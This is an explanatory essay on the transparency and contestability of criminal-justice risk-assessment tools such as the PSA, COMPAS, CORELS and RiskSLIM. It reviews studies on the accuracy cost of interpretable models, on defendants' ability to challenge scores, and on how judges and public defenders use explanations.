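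Publishing the points also lets people object to them. A pending charge, which has not been proved, adds 3 points to the new-arrest total, while a felony conviction adds 1. There may be a sound statistical reason for this gap, and it is smaller for the many people with felony convictions who also get 2 points for a past sentence to incarceration. But a defendant who had only the list of measures would not know about the gap and so could not question it.

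The arithmetic above would not count as an official score, because the organization's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids assessors to score by hand, to avoid human error. It also requires each report to show the defendant's result on all nine measures, so a lawyer can check the software's sum. Such checks are worth making even with a tool this simple. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) reports that courts had relied on miscalculated PSA scores in serious cases, and that one such mistake led to a lawsuit.

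### Rules and points learned from data

Criminologists have written short scores by hand for about a century. A computer can also search for them, and the results can be surprisingly brief. Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people from Broward County to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their program, CORELS, found this rule list, which a reader works through from the top until a rule applies:

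1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The program starts with a stock of about 122 conditions, each combining at most two facts, such as "aged 18 to 20" and "male". It then looks for the ordered list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

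$$\text{share of people misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

The number $\lambda$, set here to 0.005, is the penalty for each extra rule, so a rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least half a percentage point. There are about 25 billion ways to put five of the 122 conditions in order, too many for the program to try them all. Each person's prediction comes from the first rule that applies, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. Once the opening rules of a list have made too many mistakes to beat the best list found so far, the program discards every list that begins with them. It finishes with a proof that no other list built from these conditions does better on the training data.

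In tests on people whose records the program had not used, the rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. This difference is far smaller than the variation between test groups, and it is hard to defend a secret questionnaire that does no better than a four-line rule list. Neither result is impressive, since predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right about 55 percent of the time in these data.

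The rule list is not a good tool for a court either, and anyone who reads it can see why, because it predicts a new charge for every man under 21, including those with no record. Angelino and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not a proposal, and note that such models do not account for how serious each kind of mistake is. The rule list also produces much the same racial gap as COMPAS, with more false positives among Black defendants. The program never used race, even when it could. The researchers suggest that the gap arises because Black defendants in the data were younger and had more past crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6 for white defendants.

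Short rules can be unstable too. When the program ran ten times, each time on a different nine-tenths of the data, some of the resulting lists predicted a new charge for a 24-year-old with two prior offenses and others did not. This is predictive multiplicity again, although with a published list the 24-year-old can at least see what it predicts for them.

Point scores allow finer distinctions than a yes or no. A program called RiskSLIM looks for a small set of measures and whole-number points that together predict well, with a similar charge for each measure it adds. Rudin warns that fitting an ordinary weighted sum and rounding the weights tends to give less accurate scores. For Broward County, RiskSLIM gave one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four prior misdemeanor charges, and having been charged with anything in the last three years. The total converts to a probability:

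$$P(\text{new charge within two years})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{points}-2)}}$$

Someone with no points has a risk of 12 percent. The risk is 27 percent with one point, 50 percent with two and 73 percent with three. The score for Kentucky uses the same formula but only one measure, the number of past arrests that led to a conviction. A person gets one point for two such arrests, two points for three or four, and three points for five or more.

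### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Both of these point scores come from Wang and colleagues, who made the most thorough comparison of simple and opaque models on criminal records. They had usable records for 1,954 people in Broward County and 250,778 in Kentucky, with about 40 measures per person, nearly all about age or criminal history. They predicted six kinds of new offense within six months and within two years, and tested every model on people left out of its training. In Kentucky, a new offense counted only if it ended in a conviction. The Broward records did not allow this restriction, so any new charge counted there.

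The table gives their results for predicting any new offense within two years, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | What a reader would see | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | A large collection of decision trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Logistic regression | One long weighted sum | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | A graph for each measure, plus a few combinations | 0.664 | 0.751 |
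| Additive stumps | A table of points (28 rows in Kentucky) | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| RiskSLIM | Three one-point questions | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| PSA | Seven measures with points | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | A secret formula | 0.631 | not tested |

In Broward County, opacity did not improve the results. The best score came from a plain weighted sum, which the researchers classed as non-interpretable only because it had so many terms. But with fewer than 2,000 people in the data, scores varied by about 0.02 between test groups, so the order of the models means little. The Kentucky scores are much steadier, and there XGBoost did best on all twelve prediction problems. Its lead over the best interpretable model was small, less than 0.01 on the two-year problems and up to 0.015 on the six-month ones. It beat the three-question score by 0.05.

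The accuracy lost by making a model simple enough to publish therefore depends on how short the model has to be. Suppose about 204 of 1,000 Kentucky defendants will reoffend, and each model flags the 200 it rates riskiest. If scores follow bell curves, XGBoost would catch roughly 93 of the reoffenders, the 28-row table 90 and the three-question score 81. The bell curves are only an approximation, especially for a score with four possible values, but they indicate the rough size of the differences. A legislature might reasonably accept catching three fewer reoffenders per 1,000 defendants in exchange for a table that a defendant can check with a calculator. It would be harder to justify catching twelve fewer just to make the calculator unnecessary.

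The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two existing tools. Wang and colleagues trained their models on local records and on the exact outcome they later tested. The developers of the PSA wanted to predict arrests before trial, and those of COMPAS seem to have designed theirs for people on parole. The results are good evidence that a county with enough records can build a better tool for itself, but weaker evidence that the older tools perform badly at the tasks they were designed for.

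### Moving a model to another place

Using a model in a different state from the one where it was trained can reduce its accuracy more than keeping it short does. For the same two-year prediction, XGBoost scored 0.659 in Broward County when trained there, but 0.617 when trained in Kentucky. In Kentucky, it scored 0.757 when trained there and 0.689 when trained in Broward County. The simple models did no better. The 28-row type of model dropped from 0.747 to 0.653 in Kentucky when trained in Broward County instead.

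Age is one likely reason. The chance of a new offense was highest between about 18 and 29 in Broward County, but peaked in the early to mid-30s in Kentucky. Almost every point score that RiskSLIM built for Broward County used age, while the Kentucky scores relied mostly on arrests and other criminal history. Part of the loss may also come from counting charges in one place and convictions in the other.

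These figures support the advice of Wang and colleagues to build tools locally and keep updating them, but they leave some room for a national tool. The PSA scored 0.711 in Kentucky, slightly above every model trained in Broward County, perhaps because its developers drew on data from hundreds of jurisdictions instead of one. Because its formula is public, any county with arrest records can also test the PSA on them without asking a vendor. A drawback of frequent updates is that a defendant needs the version that was in force on the day of the assessment.

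### The case for a right to a glass box

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that defendants should have a right to AI that lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand. They would allow an opaque system only if the government proved that it needed one. At present, the defendant often bears the burden instead, as when New York's highest court required a defendant to show a particular need to see the code of DNA software.

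They call it a myth that opaque systems are more accurate. Judges who believe the myth treat disclosure as a threat to public safety. If a readable model performs as well, the government loses nothing by using it and has no good reason to override a defendant's rights. They add that criminal records are full of errors, which lawyers and judges cannot catch in a system they don't understand.

One of their examples is a federal case from New York City in which a judge ordered the medical examiner's office to disclose the source code of its software for analyzing DNA mixtures. Concerns about accuracy then emerged, and the office stopped using the software. A Pennsylvania appeals court had earlier refused to let independent scientists review a similar program, reasoning that the company could not sell it if it were available for free.

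The DNA cases are strong evidence against secrecy but weaker evidence against complexity, because experts found the problems by reading code that no juror could have followed. A right to see the code would have been enough in New York, and would also be enough for COMPAS if its formula is as short as it appears. The right to a simple model matters most for learned models.

Garrett and Rudin also overstate the evidence when they write that opaque AI "performs predictably worse" in settings like criminal justice. In a Kentucky study that Rudin co-wrote, it performed slightly better on every problem. Their proposal is still defensible, because the government would struggle to show that a gain of 0.01 justifies taking away a defendant's ability to check the score. But the wording of a rule would matter. In her earlier paper, Rudin considered banning an opaque model whenever an interpretable one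 performs equally well. A vendor could escape that ban with any measurable lead. She also considered a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be a small burden, and it would give courts the figure they need to judge whether the opacity is worthwhile.

### When accuracy might be worth opacity

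The opposing view is that less accurate scores harm people, including defendants whom judges detain needlessly and victims of crimes that a better prediction might have prevented. If an opaque model really makes fewer of these mistakes, requiring a readable one harms someone. A defendant might well prefer a correct low score without reasons to a mistaken high one with them. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Garrett and Rudin quote, warned in 2013 that requiring interpretability could make predictions less accurate.

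Ryberg and Petersen (2022), in *Sentencing and the Conflict Between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency*, question whether the choice between accuracy and transparency is as stark as both sides assume. They argue that a loss of accuracy does not by itself show a genuine ethical conflict, and that a genuine conflict may be resolvable without trading one value for the other. Sentencing is a plausible example of losing accuracy without an ethical conflict. If it is wrong to lengthen a sentence because of crimes a person may commit later, a better forecast of those crimes does not improve the sentence, and a court that gives up the forecast loses nothing of moral value. Where the conflict is genuine, a court might let a defense expert rerun an opaque model on corrected records, which would answer the defendant's main question without simplifying the model.

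It is also hard to decide what counts as better. *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* (2025) argues that the obvious criteria for saying that an algorithm outperforms a judge fail ethical scrutiny, and that sound ones would need a theory of how to distribute punishment, which philosophers have not yet developed far enough. A model that leads by 0.01 or 0.05 ranks people better by their chance of a new conviction, but courts using it would not necessarily hand down better sentences.

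On the evidence so far, Garrett and Rudin have the better case where a tool can work from a few dozen facts about age and criminal history, as the models in these comparisons did. The COMPAS questionnaire also covers work, education and drug use, but in Broward County COMPAS was less accurate than the best interpretable models, which did not use that information. The case for opacity is stronger when the only alternative is a three-question score, or when a model works from material that does not fit in a table, such as the full text of a case file. None of the comparisons above tested models that use such material, and a large gain in accuracy from one could change this assessment. The party proposing an opaque model is best placed to measure that gain, which is a practical reason to give that party the burden of proof, as Garrett and Rudin want.

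### What the Public Safety Assessment's formula omits

The PSA's points are public, but in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) found that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, the philanthropy that created the tool, had released neither the data nor the statistical model behind them. They argue that the common concern about people gaming a formula they can see does not justify this secrecy, because the formula is already public and nobody can easily tamper with a record of past convictions.

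Even the size of the original dataset is unclear. The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) describes 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, which tested the tool in New Mexico, gives the figure as about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. Both may be right if the developers collected the larger number of cases and used the smaller, but a reader can't tell from the formula.

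The missing work matters because the formula contains choices that the data cannot have determined. A defendant gets 2 points toward a new-arrest score the day before turning 23 and none on the birthday, though nobody's behavior changes that abruptly. The developers presumably accepted the jump to keep the tool simple, and without their data outsiders can't tell how much accuracy a smoother rule would have gained. Faddoul and colleagues also doubt that the effects of age and past convictions add up, as the formula assumes. Researchers with local records can test whether the whole score predicts well, but they cannot reconstruct why the developers chose 3 points for a pending charge.

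The formula also does not show how often it is wrong. The 22-year-old's score of 5 is a rank, without the probability that comes with a RiskSLIM total. Faddoul and colleagues sketch an alternative that gives an error rate with every prediction and leaves the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too great.

A score of 5 also doesn't determine the conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each local court system writes its own table matching scores to conditions, so the same 22-year-old could face different conditions in two counties that assign the same points. Some places have also added overrides. In San Francisco, certain charges, including murder, led to a recommendation against release regardless of the score. A defendant there could have checked every point, found no mistake, and still not known from the formula why the recommendation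 was against release.

Idaho's statute on pretrial tools opens a builder's data to the public, including much of what the foundation held back. If an Idaho court uses the PSA, a defendant may have a legal right to records showing where the 3 points for a pending charge came from.

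## How defendants and judges use what is disclosed

A defendant who has the PSA's full table of points, and even the records behind it, still has to persuade someone to change the decision. Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision and have it overturned if it is wrong. Several papers from 2026 try to work out what evidence a challenge needs. Other researchers have studied what people do with explanations and predictions. Judges misread them or set them aside, defense lawyers did not use a prediction tool available to them, and members of the public became less inclined to appeal.

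### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, begin by defining a wrong decision. They call a decision *normatively correct* if it matches the fact that the decision maker cares about but cannot observe. Suppose a court wants to rate as high risk exactly those people whom police would arrest again. If $y=1$ for these people and $y=0$ for everyone else, the normatively correct rating is $y$.

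No court knows $y$ in advance, so it settles for a probability and a threshold $\tau$. A rating is *epistemically correct* if it follows from the true probability for people with this defendant's measures $x$:

$$d(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ P(y=1\mid x)>\tau,\ \text{ and 0 otherwise}$$

The actual rating replaces the true probability with the model's estimate $\hat p$, and the true measures with the recorded ones, $\tilde x$:

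$$\hat d(\tilde x)=1\ \text{ if }\ \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau,\ \text{ and 0 otherwise}$$

An epistemically incorrect rating can therefore come from a bad model or a bad record.

Suppose the court treats any risk of rearrest above 25 percent as high, and police rearrest 40 percent of people with a certain set of measures. Rating all of them as high risk is epistemically correct because 40 percent is above the threshold. The rating is normatively incorrect for the 60 in every 100 who are not rearrested, but none of them can prove it with the measures the tool uses, because they have the same measures as the other 40.

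Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately take the court's aims and threshold for granted in both definitions, because an institution has trouble dismissing a challenge based on its own principles. The framework doesn't help a defendant who thinks 25 percent is too low a threshold for detention, or who objects to punishing people for future crimes.

### What an explanation can prove about one case

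Explanations seem most useful for challenging a decision when they clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and found that it rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for a loan of 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the model has made a mistake somewhere, and the applicant will naturally conclude that the mistake was rejecting them.

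An absurd explanation does not prove that the defendant's rating is wrong, as a model they constructed for their proofs shows. The model uses a single measure, running from 0 to 1, that equals the person's true risk. The tool's estimate is twice the measure up to 0.5, where it reaches 100 percent, and then falls steadily to zero at 1. The threshold for high risk is 50 percent. A defendant whose measure is 0.70 gets an estimate of 60 percent and is rated high risk. According to a counterfactual explanation, a measure of 0.76 would have lowered the estimate to 48 percent, which is low risk. The defendant can fairly call this absurd, because a worse record would have earned a better rating. But the defendant's own rating is correct, since their true risk is 70 percent. The tool's mistake is that it would rate a person at 0.76 as low risk.

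LIME and anchors have the same limitation. For someone at 0.60, LIME would correctly show that the estimate falls as the true risk rises. That is backwards, yet the tool rates everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 correctly. An anchor can conflict with a belief that certain facts should be enough for a good outcome, but this too may only show that the tool misjudges someone similar. All of this assumes that the person's common sense is sound, which it sometimes isn't. For example, a lender has a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

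Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that when an explanation clashes with a correct intuition, this proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. They consider this a very weak signal, because most models make errors somewhere. Their argument is convincing about what the clash proves, but it may be too dismissive of the clash as evidence. Their credit model, a decision tree grown without limit, was right about 68 percent of test cases, whereas accepting every applicant would have been right about 70 percent. An applicant who used the strange counterfactual to get the bank to examine its model would have helped everyone, even if the bank then confirmed the rejection.

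### Three kinds of evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that go further: wrong input values, equally good models that give different predictions, and facts that the tool did not take into account.

Wrong values are the simplest case. If a defendant proves that a recorded value is false, and the tool gives a different rating with the true value, the original rating was epistemically incorrect. This proof assumes that the model is right, but an agency that relies on the model can hardly argue otherwise. The defendant with the disputed arrest meets this standard under toy Model A. Under Model B, the agency should still correct the record, but the rating remains high. To find out which situation they are in, people need to see their recorded values and test other values on the model, which the paper calls what-if access.

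Disagreement between models is harder to use. Suppose an agency's way of building tools could have produced 100 equally good models, of which 60 rate a defendant as high risk and 40 as low. If the correct rating is high, 40 of the models are wrong, and if it is low, 60 are. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about this defendant. In general,

$$P(\text{error})\ \ge\ \min\{\text{share rating high},\ \text{share rating low}\}$$

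This figure can never exceed 50 percent, so it cannot by itself show that a rating is more likely wrong than right. It also ignores whether the agency's own model is in the majority or the minority. If 90 of the 100 models rate a defendant as low risk and the agency uses one of the other ten, the formula guarantees only a 10 percent chance of error, although the defendant seems to have strong grounds for complaint. Disagreement among models looks more like a reason to doubt a rating than evidence that warrants reversal, which is how the paper classifies it. A court would then need a rule for doubtful cases, such as the one Singh and Castillo suggest for Catalonia, which favors the defendant.

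Overlooked facts are facts outside the tool's measures that would change the right answer. A student flagged for cheating by software can produce early drafts of the essay. A defendant can show that they have finished drug treatment, if the tool doesn't consider treatment. Only this kind of evidence might show that someone in the group of 100 from the earlier example belongs with the 60.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that ideal predictions based on more evidence lead, on average, to no more normatively incorrect decisions than those based on less. This holds if the threshold is 50 percent, but it can fail at the lower thresholds that courts are likely to use. Suppose that 100 defendants all have a 20 percent risk on the tool's measures. With a threshold of 25 percent, the court rates them all as low risk and is wrong about 20. The court then learns another fact that separates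 them into 50 people with a 30 percent risk and 50 with a 10 percent risk. It now rates the first 50 as high risk, is wrong about 35 of them, and misses 5 reoffenders among the rest, which doubles the number of wrong ratings to 40.

The principle still holds if errors are weighted by how bad the court considers them. A court that sets its threshold at 25 percent in effect treats a missed reoffender as three times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the extra fact reduces total harm from 60 to 50. It therefore serves the court's aims, but in this example it does so by flagging 35 people who would not have reoffended. More evidence about defendants does not always help them. The case for letting defendants add facts they choose is stronger, because they will mostly bring facts that help them, and the prosecution can respond.

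The three kinds of evidence call for different levels of disclosure:

| Evidence | What the defendant needs | What a list of measures contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded value is wrong | The recorded values, plus either the weights or a rerun with the correct value | Which entries to ask for |
| Equally good models disagree | The data behind the tool, or a count from an agency that has trained rival models | Nothing |
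| The tool overlooked a fact | The list of measures, and someone willing to weigh the fact | Which facts the tool did not take in |

A list of measures therefore gives real support only to a challenge based on a fact the measures leave out. Even then, the defendant has to check that the list doesn't already cover the fact. A steady job, for example, adds little if employment is on the list. The list also doesn't show how much the fact should lower the risk, and usually no model exists that could calculate this. The person challenging the decision must then explain why the fact matters, which in a dispute with a bank tends to mean negotiating. Defendants have an advantage because a bail or sentencing hearing already gives them a judge who can listen to such an argument.

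Counting rival models is the least realistic demand. An agency that trains them itself could pick ones that agree with its decision, so Freiesleben and colleagues want a random sample of plausible, high-performing models, drawn without regard to the person's values. They argue that the GDPR may already give people in the European Union a legal right to all three kinds of evidence. However, the GDPR does not cover criminal courts.

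### Winning a review or only starting one

Much of the disagreement about explanations is about what a challenge is supposed to achieve. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that is enough to trigger a review. They adopt the lower standard, triggering a review, which requires only a serious possibility of error. An error in a case close to the defendant's could meet this standard, at least where it conflicts with common sense as plainly as in the credit example.

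They also accept a ground for challenge that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out. A counterfactual can be enough to justify demanding that an employer revoke its decision, for example if it shows that the applicant would have got an interview had they been white. The applicant can still complain about the role of race even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have altered the result. This seems right, so an agency should not be able to answer such a complaint by pointing to a smaller change.

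Huang and Grote find counterfactuals disappointing for most other purposes. In one example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. Showing her the record would always expose the mistake, whereas a counterfactual would do so only if it happened to mention that ratio. Even checking for discrimination takes a lot of work, because a tool might treat white men differently while ignoring race and sex taken separately. With $n$ suspect yes/no measures, there are $2^n-1$ altered records to test, which is 7 for three measures and 1,023 for ten. The organization that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the damaging ones.

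Their remedy is to let people query the model themselves, several times, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the tool. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right in more detail. Anyone harmed by a decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to request access to the version used. They could submit up to 50 altered records and see the resulting scores, but not the code. They could appeal if a change moved the result across the threshold or moved them more than 15 percentile points, and the organization would then have to justify the difference. In Stewart's example, a hiring tool scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42 and rejects her. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, above the threshold of 0.60.

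Freiesleben and colleagues' reasoning implies that Maria has shown at most that the tool is wrong about somebody. Stewart's reasoning still gives her a case that the employer must answer. The two positions are compatible if her appeal leads to a review, as Stewart proposes, rather than an automatic reversal. Stewart's lower standard suits risk scores because rerunning a score takes little effort, while wrongly detaining someone does great harm.

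There is sharper disagreement about who can do the testing. Stewart expects people to manage without a lawyer, but Huang and Grote doubt that they would know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not know which habits to mention to a doctor. A limit of 50 queries is also enough to test every combination of five suspect measures but not of six, so people could use up their queries on the wrong measures. In practice, defense lawyers should do the testing for criminal defendants, and they can do it on paper for a short public formula such as the PSA.

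Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that a machine makes the whole decision, but a judge who reads a score can always say that it made no difference, as the sentencing judge did in *Loomis*. Stewart replies that if the score influenced the judge, someone has to explain why a small change moves the score so much, and if it did not, it is unclear why the court uses it. This objection is awkward for the court, but it doesn't get the defendant a new sentence.

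### The evidence from 168 legal cases

Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025, and recorded how much evidence the challengers had obtained. Among cases that had ended, challengers with at least some access to inputs, outputs or logic succeeded in 101 of 109. Those with no access succeeded in 1 of 11, a case about California's unemployment agency, through public and legislative pressure.

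The quality of the organization's explanation made no visible difference. Challengers with access to evidence won 94 percent of cases whether the explanation was detailed or absent. All four challengers who got a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

Stewart says that these figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and challengers with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such challengers would probably win more often anyway. One person did all the coding, and one table lists 10 losses without access while another lists 12. Stewart also writes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged COMPAS's opacity as "a significant problem", but the phrase comes from one justice's separate opinion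 and refers to the court's own lack of understanding.

The losses are more informative than the overall rates. In six of them, the challengers had thoroughly examined an internet platform's algorithms but lost because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post. Defendants can also face legal obstacles even when they can show how a score was produced. A defendant who proved that sex had raised a COMPAS score would still face a ruling from Wisconsin's highest court that using gender makes the scores more accurate.

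### Eight judges and a counterfactual

A defense lawyer who has the right evidence must still persuade a judge to use it. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, showed counterfactual explanations to eight sitting state judges, four from a Mountain state and four from a Southwestern state. The judges had served for an average of 16.4 years, and all worked in jurisdictions that use the PSA.

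Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants, whom the researchers had based on 500 real cases from an Iowa county. A judge saw the charge, the PSA's measures, the scores and a recommendation on a scale from A, the least restrictive, to F. After deciding, the judge saw every change to a single item in the record that would have altered the recommendation, such as one fewer missed hearing, and could revise the decision. Judges completed an average of 4.4 cases.

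All eight judges at first thought the hypothetical changes were real. One asked whether the defendant now had only one missed hearing. Another was confused because some changes made the recommendation stricter and others made it more lenient, and they could not both be true of the same person. Judges who saw a hypothetical pending charge asked what it was. A judge who detains someone because of a conviction that exists only in an explanation has probably violated that person's right to due process.

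After seeing this in the first four interviews, the researchers gave the other four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals are and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain one correctly, but they showed the same confusion when they reached the cases.

Once the judges understood that nothing about the defendant had changed, they ignored the counterfactuals. The study's title is one judge's answer when asked whether they would revise a decision. The researchers had hoped that judges would use the explanations to gauge how sensitive the tool was, and perhaps trust it less if one missed hearing greatly changed its recommendation. Only one judge described doing anything like this, and only if a single change moved the recommendation by several steps.

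Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is responsible. Lawyers constantly ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently, for example whether a victim would have escaped injury if a driver had slowed down. They do not ask what would have happened if the driver had been somebody with a different criminal record. A counterfactual explanation addresses a question close to that one, but about how the model's output would change.

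The judges' reaction is fairly reasonable, because if the record is accurate, a different recommendation for a different record is not evidence about this defendant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove roughly this point. Judges would probably react differently if the defense disputed an entry in the record. "Without the pending charge, which the court dismissed in March, the score is 3 instead of 5" is a claim about what happened, which judges routinely assess. None of the invented cases included a disputed fact, so the study provides little evidence about the use of counterfactuals that matters most to a defendant.

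Publishing a formula does not ensure that judges know it. One of the eight judges objected that the PSA had given a young defendant with no record a new-arrest score of 2, and thought the tool must be counting the current charge. Under the published table, being 22 or younger is enough for that score.

### Whether judges use the scores

Judges often say the scores hardly matter to them. Several of the eight judges told Yacoby and colleagues that they looked mainly at the charge and the defendant's history, and one reported never looking at the PSA's recommendations when deciding. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania about the state's sentencing risk tool, which was meant to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time".

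Judges' accounts of their own decisions are weak evidence of what affects those decisions. Other answers in the PSA study suggest that the recommendations do influence judges. One judge said they followed the recommendation when the scores were at either extreme, another deferred to it for consistency unless the gap was large, and a third said that trainers had asked judges to follow it while researchers evaluated the tool. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the sentences judges imposed instead of their stated views, and found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk scores. Judges also departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. Adopting risk assessment produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

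A successful challenge to the score changes nothing if the judge really ignores it. The challenge does matter if the judge uses the score without realizing or admitting it, but the defense may not be able to show that. A defense lawyer can't tell which kind of judge they are facing, so it makes sense to correct the score first and then argue the facts about the charge and the record, which are what most judges say they care about.

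### Public defenders who left a prediction tool unused

Defense lawyers can be just as reluctant to use an algorithm meant to help them. For *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used the software so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences.

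Inaccuracy does not explain this, because the software predicted sentences better than the defenders did on a quiz the researchers gave them. Interviews suggested other reasons. The lawyers wanted strong reasons to change how they worked and doubted that the benefits would be worth it. Some distrusted the software because it lacked information they had. Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced their trust in it.

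The lawyers distrust the software because it lacks facts they know, and sometimes they will be right to. A victim's request for leniency, for example, could matter a great deal. But the quiz suggests that, on average, knowing such facts did not make up for the software's better use of the information it had. A sensible lawyer would start from the prediction and adjust it for facts the software lacks.

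This experiment concerned forecasts of sentences, not disclosure about a risk score, and a lawyer has more reason to examine a score that the prosecution is using against a client. Still, it gives reason to doubt any plan that depends on busy defenders running 50 queries per client. They would have much less work to do if the score report itself showed how each listed entry affected the score.

### Explanations that make people less likely to appeal

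In an experiment, explanations made people more willing to accept a court decision that went against them, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 10, 2026. Researchers at University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

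On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Both averages were still above the middle of the scale. Nobody in the experiment faced a real sentence, and people who do may react differently.

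The result points in the same direction as earlier work. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people thought AI judges were less fair than human judges. The gap narrowed when the litigant got a hearing and the AI's decision was easier to interpret.

The Dublin researchers see greater trust as good for courts. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust, and respectful treatment by a court is valuable in itself. But if explanations increase trust mainly by making people feel respected, their content may matter little. The two explanations contained different information but had nearly the same effect on the intention to appeal. A vague or unfaithful explanation might have worked as well, and Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong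 recommendations.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask whether explanations of AI used in courts must be faithful to the system or only plausible. Plausibility would be enough if the goal were acceptance, but they value contesting decisions because it corrects errors and respects people's dignity. A plausible but false explanation defeats the first purpose, and arguably the second, since it wins a person's agreement by misleading them.

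Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on who stops appealing. Suppose that 1,000 people receive unfavorable decisions, that 200 of the decisions are wrong, and that every appeal against a wrong decision succeeds. If an explanation lowers the appeal rate from 60 to 45 percent for both correct and wrong decisions, courts hear 120 fewer appeals against correct decisions, but 30 more people are left with a wrong one. When prison is at stake, the harm to those 30 people outweighs the benefit of hearing fewer appeals.

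A useful explanation would reassure people whose records and ratings were right and give the others a reason to appeal. The press release does not report a comparison between right and wrong decisions, but a follow-up experiment could make one by planting a mistake, such as somebody else's arrest, in half of the participants' files. Some participants would read a general account of how the AI works, and others would see the values it had used about them. Only those who saw the values could find the mistake, and the experiment would measure how many did.

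## Whether disclosure can justify a decision

A defendant who finds somebody else's arrest in the file can point to a specific error. But often the record is accurate and the software has added up the points correctly, and the sentence may still be wrong. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about how much disclosure can help settle whether it is, partly because they disagree about who has a claim to an explanation.

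An invented case makes their answers easier to compare. Reed is 40, has no job and has one prior arrest. He pleads guilty to burglary in the county that uses Tool B, one of the two hypothetical tools with identical lists of measures. Tool B gives 3 points for unemployment, 1 for each prior arrest up to three, and 1 for being under 25. It rates anyone with at least 3 points as high risk, and Reed has 4. Because of that rating, the judge sends him to prison for a year instead of giving him probation. Wisconsin would not let a score decide a sentence in this way, but the example does so to make the arguments easier to test.

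The county publishes the list of measures but not the points, so Reed can't tell that he would have had only 1 point if he had a job. He also doesn't know that most older, unemployed people with at most one arrest do not reoffend.

### What Dancy thinks we need to know

Dancy (2023), in the chapter *Transparency* of *Artificial Justice*, argues that to justify using an algorithm in decisions about other people, we always need to know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If it predicts what a person will do, we also need to know which facts influence the prediction. We can get the accuracy figures from statistics, and a tester can find the influential facts without reading the code, by changing the inputs and observing the output.

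The condition about error is demanding because equally accurate tools, such as Tools A and B, can wrongly flag different people. Where the two disagree, Tool A's false alarms fall on young people with jobs and Tool B's fall on older people without jobs. A county that knows this has to defend its choice of who bears the mistakes. Disclosing the list of measures would not show the difference, because the list is the same for both tools.

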